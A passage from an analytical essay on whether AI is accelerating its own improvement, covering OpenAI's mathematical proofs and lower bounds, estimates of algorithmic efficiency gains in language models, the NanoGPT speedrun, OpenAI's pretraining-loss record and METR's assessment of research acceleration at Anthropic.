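Both plateaus had lasted for decades, and many capable people had failed to get past them. The mathematician Gil Kalai had organised large online collaborations on two open problems, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and a question about families of sets in 2015–16, but neither succeeded. OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). In terms of Yudkowsky's climber, the AI reached rungs that its human helpers could not, so it did not need a boost from them there.

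It is harder to say how much research this took. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used or how much people steered it. There is also no list of the problems it tried and failed to solve, so the published proofs are a sample of successes, like the inhabited planets in Carter's argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October release, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. The success rate would be very high if the model had attempted 50 problems and low if it had attempted 10,000.

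Mathematics is also close to the best case for gains from faster thinking. It requires no training runs, and a program can check a proof, so the input bottlenecks that might slow AI research hardly apply.

These results are strong evidence that AI can now complete some very hard steps. But if an algorithm is faster only on matrices too large to store, it does not speed up the AI systems that found it. The ideas may lead to practical methods later, but they have not so far.

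### Where a ladder ends

Merge sort is over eighty years old, and nobody has found a way to sort with far fewer comparisons because none exists. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. A million names can be in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million), and telling them apart takes at least 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort needs at most 18.95 million, so no method can reduce the worst-case number by more than about 2.4%.

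This kind of proof is called a lower bound. Among the half of Sherry and Thompson's families that barely improved, some may need a very hard step to improve further, while others had little room to improve because their first algorithms were already close to such a bound.

Matrix multiplication has now reached a limit too. In November 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the exponent can't go below 2.25. Many researchers had expected it to fall to 2, the lowest value possible given that an algorithm has to write down *n*² numbers.

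The limit on the exponent still leaves room for much faster algorithms at practical sizes. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports the more precise result that multiplying two matrices with *n* rows takes at least *n*^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions. For 1,024 rows that is about 3 million, whereas Strassen's method uses 282 million. The proof does not rule out an algorithm that uses 95 times fewer multiplications at that size, though it gives no reason to think one exists.

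Another November result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The fast method from the 1960s takes about *N* log *N* operations on *N* data points. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post on the new results, reports that OpenAI proved the number of operations needed is close to *N* times the square root of log *N*. Ignoring constant factors, the largest possible speedup on a billion data points is about 5.5-fold, which is a small step after sixty years.

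Proofs like these are rare. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the matrix paper also contained a lower bound for checking whether a list has any duplicates. In the standard model of computer circuits, the work must grow slightly faster than the length of the list. Nobody had previously proved even that much for problems of this kind. Nobody has a useful lower bound for training an AI model, so estimates of how much more efficient training could become start from comparisons with the brain.

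Theorists often relied on assumptions where they lacked proofs. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain type of logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many papers used it to argue that existing algorithms for other problems were close to the best possible. OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Further improvements may therefore be possible for some problems where progress seemed to have ended.

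A method can also reach its limit while other methods could still do better. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad class of refinements to the method then used for matrix multiplication could never bring the exponent below 2.3078. A different method went lower. In October 2026 Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of the new method could not get below 2.25. A separate proof a month later showed that no other method could either.

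## Where the efficiency gains of language models came from

A sorting program either puts a list in order or it doesn't, so two correct programs differ only in how many steps they take. Language models also differ in how good their answers are, so researchers compare how much computation each year's methods need to reach the same score.

### Computation for a fixed score

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early measurement of this kind from OpenAI, tracked how much computation it took to train a model to match the 2012 score of a program called AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, it took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

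Epoch AI's first estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, put the rate of progress twice as high. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the computation needed to predict the next word of a text equally well had halved every eight months, or fallen about threefold a year. Between 2012 and 2023, it fell about 22,000-fold.

Later estimates of efficiency gains range from threefold to twentyfold a year, and some have margins of error running from 2 to 200. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

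These ranges are so wide because developers seldom publish how much computation they used, and models reach near-maximum scores on most tests within a few years, so researchers may have only two or three models from which to estimate a trend. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. A trend line through those two models would show efficiency improving fivefold every month, or about 244-million-fold every year.

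Statistical models avoid such absurd results but depend on their assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### The price of an answer

Prices are easier to observe than training computation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

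The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This could be because the easiest efficiency gains come first or, as Roodman and Bye suggest, because a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Other ways of measuring prices give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, over 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year, while the price at constant quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering used enough extra tokens to outweigh the fall in price per token. The gap between a halving and a 13-fold fall is probably partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest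 model at each score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu also found that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the constant-quality index a great deal.

Even a perfect price index would not measure training efficiency. Training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends uses computation less efficiently but makes every later answer cheaper. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that developers of leading models make this trade, exceeding the recommended ratio of text to model size by up to 100 times.

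Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, also lowers prices. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance and took 3% as much computation to train. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the large model, which has to exist first. Distillation therefore makes existing abilities cheaper but does little to produce new ones.

Steven Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), he responds to an estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025) that algorithms alone make models about three times cheaper to run each year. A commenter objected that distillation should bring a single gain, when developers first use it. Byrnes replied that the large models keep improving. If a developer distils last year's best model into one with 100 billion parameters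 and this year's into one with 40 billion, the two small models may score the same, so the price falls even though the method of distillation hasn't changed.

### Taking a modern model apart

A 22,000-fold efficiency gain could come from a hundred small improvements or from two or three very large ones. To find out which, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known changes (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

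They began with a small transformer of modern design and replaced one part at a time with an older version. The parts included the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, the way the model represents word order, the step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training). Most of the modern versions each saved less than half of the computation.

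The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading type of language model before the transformer that reads text one word at a time. At this small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of them must overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then added other people's estimates for three changes they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. This raised the total to about 76-fold, still about 290 times too small to match the 22,000-fold figure.

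Most of the missing gain turned up when they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20 million for the LSTM. The better the performance they asked for, the larger the transformer's advantage. At one level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

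| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of progress, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of this progress. At least up to 2023, the efficiency gains of language models seem to have come from one huge step, one moderate step and many small ones.

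The size of the huge step is very uncertain because the experiments stop roughly five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the table. If the difference in slope between the two curves were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be about 36,000-fold. In both cases, the same two changes would still supply most of the gain. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train transformers at large scale and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

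A large efficiency gain is not necessarily hard to find, so the size of the transformer's gain is little evidence of how much research it took. The transformer came out in 2017, twenty years after the LSTM, but the paper that introduced it had only eight authors. In 2005, few people had the chips to benefit from such a design, and few were looking for one.

### A saving that grows with the size of the run

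The transformer and the Chinchilla balance are both scale-dependent improvements. Such improvements can make progress look steady even when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose a new method reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 20 in a run of 10²⁴. If a laboratory adopts the method at 10²⁰ operations, makes no further changes, and increases its training computation tenfold every year, its efficiency gain will grow from twofold to twentyfold in four years.

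| Year | Operations in the largest run | Operations the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 times |
| 1 | 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 3.6 times |
| 2 | 10²² | 6.3 × 10²² | 6.3 times |
| 3 | 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |

Efficiency rises by 78% a year for four years when measured against the old method, but does not rise at all relative to the method the laboratory already uses. If the laboratory had stopped buying chips in year 0, the saving over the old method would have stayed at twofold.

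Anyone who tracked a single fixed score would notice this error. The computation needed to match the model from year 0 would halve once, when the laboratory switched methods, and then stay the same. The error comes from comparing ever larger runs with an old method while assuming that the new method reduces computation by the same proportion at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in computation can't explain, which includes the extra benefit of using an old idea at a larger scale.

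Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in a realistic case. They considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The Chinchilla balance is close to the invented example. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that developers with more computation use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more data. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much computation this correction saves. It gives a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The formula assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and for many models nobody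 outside the company knows whether they had.

This also helps to explain why the mistake lasted two years. Byrnes points out that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs. A step like this is hard for a laboratory with few chips but becomes fairly easy with many.

James Tillman of Forethought develops this point in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), where he argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Tillman also thinks that scale-dependent improvements are more common than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They treat mixture of experts as a twofold efficiency gain at every scale, but he cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a twentyfold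 gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with computation.

Using an earlier version of the LSTM comparison, Tillman calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of that slower progress comes from the switch to the transformer.

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without this growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available training computation caps the gains from better algorithms. Automated researchers might then find excellent algorithms but gain little from them until more chips arrived. But Tillman thinks the evidence is mixed. If each new scale makes new improvements possible, a laboratory whose chips could support far larger runs than today's might have many ideas left to explore, even if it got no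 more chips.

Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he once did, partly because the usual estimates of *r* count gains from larger training runs as the product of research. But he also notes that models improved a good deal in the year before his essay although training computation hardly grew, which scale-dependence can't easily explain. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

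### Better data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone produced such a gain, because the two models' designs are not very different.

The training data changed much more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the best-known case for this view, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in computation doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, one supplier of such data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

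Patel and Han tested the idea directly. They took one published training recipe (the network design, optimiser and settings) and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, while six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

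Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data with those of 2025, they measured an improvement of 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would imply.

The relative contributions of better data and better recipes may differ in the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a large one has room for almost any text. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs and hurt large ones. Patel and Han add that the main benefit of better recipes may have been to make enormous runs possible, since early designs tended to become unstable as they grew. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit.

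Data can't fully explain Epoch AI's original figure either. That estimate was based on how well models predict text, and Byrnes argues that better training data improves this only slightly. Better data raises scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning much more. A threefold annual gain in predicting text and a tenfold annual gain in test scores may therefore have largely different causes, even though both are called "algorithmic progress".

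If data supplied most of the gains, a software explosion would depend on whether AI can keep improving the data. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the argument that automated researchers should be good at this, because much of the work consists of training a small model on each candidate dataset and keeping the dataset that produces the best model. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same web archive, and the gains from selecting from a fixed archive are limited. Text written by models might get around this limit, but they did not test it.

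### Byrnes and his critics

Byrnes goes further than Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have made training at most ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% more efficient each year. He attributes most other progress to data, to longer inputs, and to new kinds of training that he doesn't think can be described in terms of efficiency.

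He also discusses the engineering that makes programs run faster on particular chips. It can bring large speedups over a careless first version, but these have a ceiling because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of this work only prevents losses. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' capacity, and a larger cluster lowers this to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. Getting back to 60% is a 1.5-fold gain, but it leaves the laboratory no more efficient than it was before the expansion. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain would therefore count the same progress twice.

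Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, counts in this way. Amodei wrote in 2025 that laboratories often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and very occasionally about 10 times. He guessed that these combine to a fourfold gain each year. Over seven years, that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. Several readers pointed out, though, that Amodei was describing the current rate, and progress may have been slower earlier. His list is still interesting as an insider's account of how large the improvements are and how often they occur. About 13 improvements of 1.2 times, multiplied together, equal one of 10 times.

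Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to GPT-2's level for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

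One critic listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that the critic credited with a twofold saving. Gundlach answered that the study deliberately covered only the period up to 2023. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised his own estimate of the gain due to learning algorithms from 3–5 times to 10 times.

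The same critic noted that Gopher, a Google DeepMind model from 2021, needed about ten times less computation than two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. The critic took this as a sign of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so the case may support his view. His explanation seems more plausible, since it would be odd for an older model to have the newer algorithms.

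A harder objection to answer, from another reader, is that training a model to reason at length should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model do what only a much larger one could do before. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more training computation, though each answer took more computation to produce. On that estimate, reasoning was a larger step than the Chinchilla correction at 2023 scale, and it came only a few years later.

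Byrnes cares about this history because he forecasts that a new approach to AI would become superintelligent after very little further research. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start using a method, and that language models fit this pattern once data is set aside, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. A further tenfold gain after 2018 is small compared with the gain from the transformer, but it is still more than three doublings and took a large field eight years.

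### A small ladder with dated steps

Leading laboratories keep most of their improvements secret, but one public contest has recorded every step. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. Everyone uses the same eight NVIDIA chips and the same kind of text. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records:

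| Record | Time in minutes | Speed-up over the previous record | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | – | Starting program |
| 2 | 31.4 | 1.43 times | Better settings and encoding of word order |
| 3 | 24.9 | 1.26 times | The Muon optimiser |
| 4 | 22.3 | 1.12 times | Improvements to Muon |
| 5 | 15.2 | 1.47 times | Several changes to the network |
| 6 | 13.1 | 1.16 times | Muon's work divided among the chips |
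| 7 | 12.0 | 1.09 times | Newer version of a software library |
| 8 | 10.8 | 1.11 times | Separate tables for reading and writing words |
| 9 | 8.2 | 1.32 times | New shortcuts through the network |
| 21 | 2.9 | 1.09 times per record, on average | Twelve further records |

No single step dominated the progress up to record 21. The largest, record 5, accounted for 14% of that progress, counted in doublings, and it combined several changes. In the comparison with LSTMs, however, the transformer accounted for 72% of the progress.

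The contest's rules partly explain this difference. Everyone starts from a transformer and trains a model of about the same size, so nobody can benefit from ideas that help only in larger runs. The rules also fix the source of the text, which limits gains from better data. That leaves small, scale-independent improvements, the kind Gundlach and colleagues found to matter least in large models. Even so, these improvements have made training about 35 times as fast in two years.

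Progress has been much less even over time than the list of records suggests:

| Date | Record | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15 |
| July 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15 |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| Early 2026 | 95 seconds | 28 |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 35 |

The contestants halved the time almost four times in the first eight months and only a little more than once in the next 17. The record barely moved for half a year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then began falling again, through many techniques that nobody had published elsewhere. The easy improvements seem to have come first, followed by a plateau and then slower progress. But nobody has counted the hours people spent on the contest, so the record may have stalled only because fewer people were working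 on it.

The gains seem to be real savings in computation. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) used AI systems to estimate how many operations each record-holder's program performed, and found that the number fell roughly in line with the training time. Faster use of the chips accounted for only a small part of the speedup. At least one of the ideas, Muon, also works at a much larger scale. The Chinese company Moonshot used it to train its Kimi K2 model.

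AI systems have also begun to compete, so far making only small improvements. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by making better use of the chips' memory. Two earlier AI systems had contributed improvements of 0.9% and 1.3%. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a system from the company Recursive had lowered the record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds.

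Prime Intellect, an AI company, let coding agents work on the contest by themselves and published the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed to see new human records to keep improving.

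## Whether AI is already speeding up its own improvement

An AI agent that improves a contest record by 3% is doing AI research, but its result doesn't show whether research as a whole has sped up. If faster research more than offsets rising difficulty (an *r* above 1), progress should accelerate as AI does more of the work, even if laboratories add chips and staff no faster than before. If research is stuck at a hard step, a laboratory could run a million more agents and make very little progress.

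A faster pace isn't enough to show that *r* is above 1, though. Suppose AI doubles a laboratory's research input once and then gets no better. If λ is 1, progress is twice as fast at first, but the laboratory uses up ideas faster, and the pace gradually returns to what it was. By then efficiency is 2^*r* times as high as it would otherwise have been, or 1.4 times if *r* is 0.5. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to keep raising research input faster than ideas get harder to find. A continuing rise in the pace is therefore better evidence that *r* is above 1 than a single doubling.

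### What a model's loss measures

Most of the new evidence comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which laboratories rarely share. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, prediction quality is a good measure of progress.

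Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures from OpenAI's post. The last two columns follow from those figures, assuming natural logarithms.

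| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small changes in loss can evidently come with very large changes in what a model can do, and nobody has a formula for converting changes in loss into changes in capability.

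Under the usual scaling laws, the loss falls towards a floor, and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Suppose the floor is 0.50, the loss is 0.90, and each tenfold increase removes a tenth of the gap. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore fall more slowly each year.

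### Three flat years and a steep one

OpenAI's pretraining loss, by contrast, has started falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model that has a lower loss.

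The first line doesn't show the plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, about as much as the whole fitted decline up to February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same. The steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

The apparent size of the acceleration depends on how one interprets that plateau. Across the whole record, the loss fell from 0.99 to below 0.80 in roughly four years, or about 0.05 a year. The pace since February is about three times that average. If the plateau delayed progress that then arrived all at once, threefold is a fairer estimate of the acceleration than sevenfold.

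Part of the curve could also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so a token covers more text on average and is harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would hide some real progress and make the plateau look flatter than it was. But the change came in 2024, so it can't have produced a bend in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries more generally that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. *Don't Worry About the Vase* expresses doubt that an artefact explains the bend, which seems right because the fall is large and appears across several models.

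OpenAI's models kept getting noticeably better during the plateau. Between 2023 and late 2025, the company improved them mostly through training after pretraining, especially by teaching them to reason at length, which does not lower the loss. Similarly, when chip clock speeds stalled, computing kept improving through other sources of progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress of this kind the loss does not capture. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on a broad index of abilities rose about half as fast at fixed loss as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for laboratories' private models, a complete stall in pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress.

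### Can anyone tell compute, data and algorithms apart?

A fall in loss can come from a bigger training run, better text or a better learning method, and the cause can't be identified from the loss alone. In a test on OpenAI's own code, the loss will also fall if the company trains on more code that resembles the sample, even if the model is no better at anything else. METR discusses which further data would help to interpret the acceleration.

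gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment by a pseudonymous writer, argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. March is close to the bend in METR's chart. On this account the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it already had for a few larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

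gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. The dates support it. A model that came out in March learned from research and training runs that began well before then, when AI agents did much less of OpenAI's research than they did by August. AI labour is a more plausible cause of the later gains, up to GPT-6.2, than of the bend itself.

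A laboratory could separate the effects of data and recipe by experiment, as Patel and Han did with public data and recipes. They had to compare test scores instead of losses because their models had learned from different kinds of text. Adding the two separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the effects were mostly independent and the method could tell them apart. OpenAI would have to run the same experiment on its private recipes and data, at a much larger scale.

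Scale-dependent improvements make it harder to separate researchers' contributions from those of added chips. Anyone who compares a large new training run with a small old one will credit researchers with some gains that came from chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so this mistake would be small, and he concludes that scale-dependence is probably not a significant drag on a software intelligence explosion. He asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

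In 2026, better methods still seem to lower the loss in pretraining, not just more chips and bigger runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how a small team without a huge stock of chips matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. With ten times as much computation, the team beat every public base model on tests of prediction.

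### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's research much more closely. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

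METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Method | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
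|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The last row cuts the acceleration by more than half. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

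METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That would rule out the most obvious alternative to a software feedback loop.

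Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure, which matters most for the feedback loop, largely on trust.

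METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. In any case, a search for bottlenecks is better at finding shortages of chips or data than hard steps, because a laboratory can't easily tell that its next important idea will take a century.

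Anthropic's figures are close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

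### One laboratory catching up with another

The best objection to METR's reading comes from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. Epoch AI had earlier found that AI progress began accelerating in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. The acceleration appeared on three of four measures of ability. The exception was a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

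The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the frontier has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's speed-up could simply be the gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year or more after OpenAI's.

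This would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. METR based that judgement partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

Part of the gain may instead have been a sudden jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump with the larger model Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation. But if there was both a jump and faster progress afterwards, less of the gain is left for AI labour to explain, because developers can make a model larger without help from AI.

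### From lines of code to research progress

Kwa (2026) bases a different estimate on the work rather than its results, asking what the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day implies about research. Kwa is a METR researcher giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

He supposes that researchers used to spend half of their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In the standard economic formula for combining two inputs, a researcher's total output then rises by

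8^0.5 = 2.83 times

The gain in total output depends little on how well code substitutes for the rest of the work. If it substitutes poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move most of their time away from coding once it became fast. AI would then have to make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time freed would raise their total output 2.75-fold. If code substitutes very well, with an elasticity of 3, they would code almost all day. AI would then have to make coding only 4.2 times as fast for the same increase in code, and total output would rise 3.07-fold.

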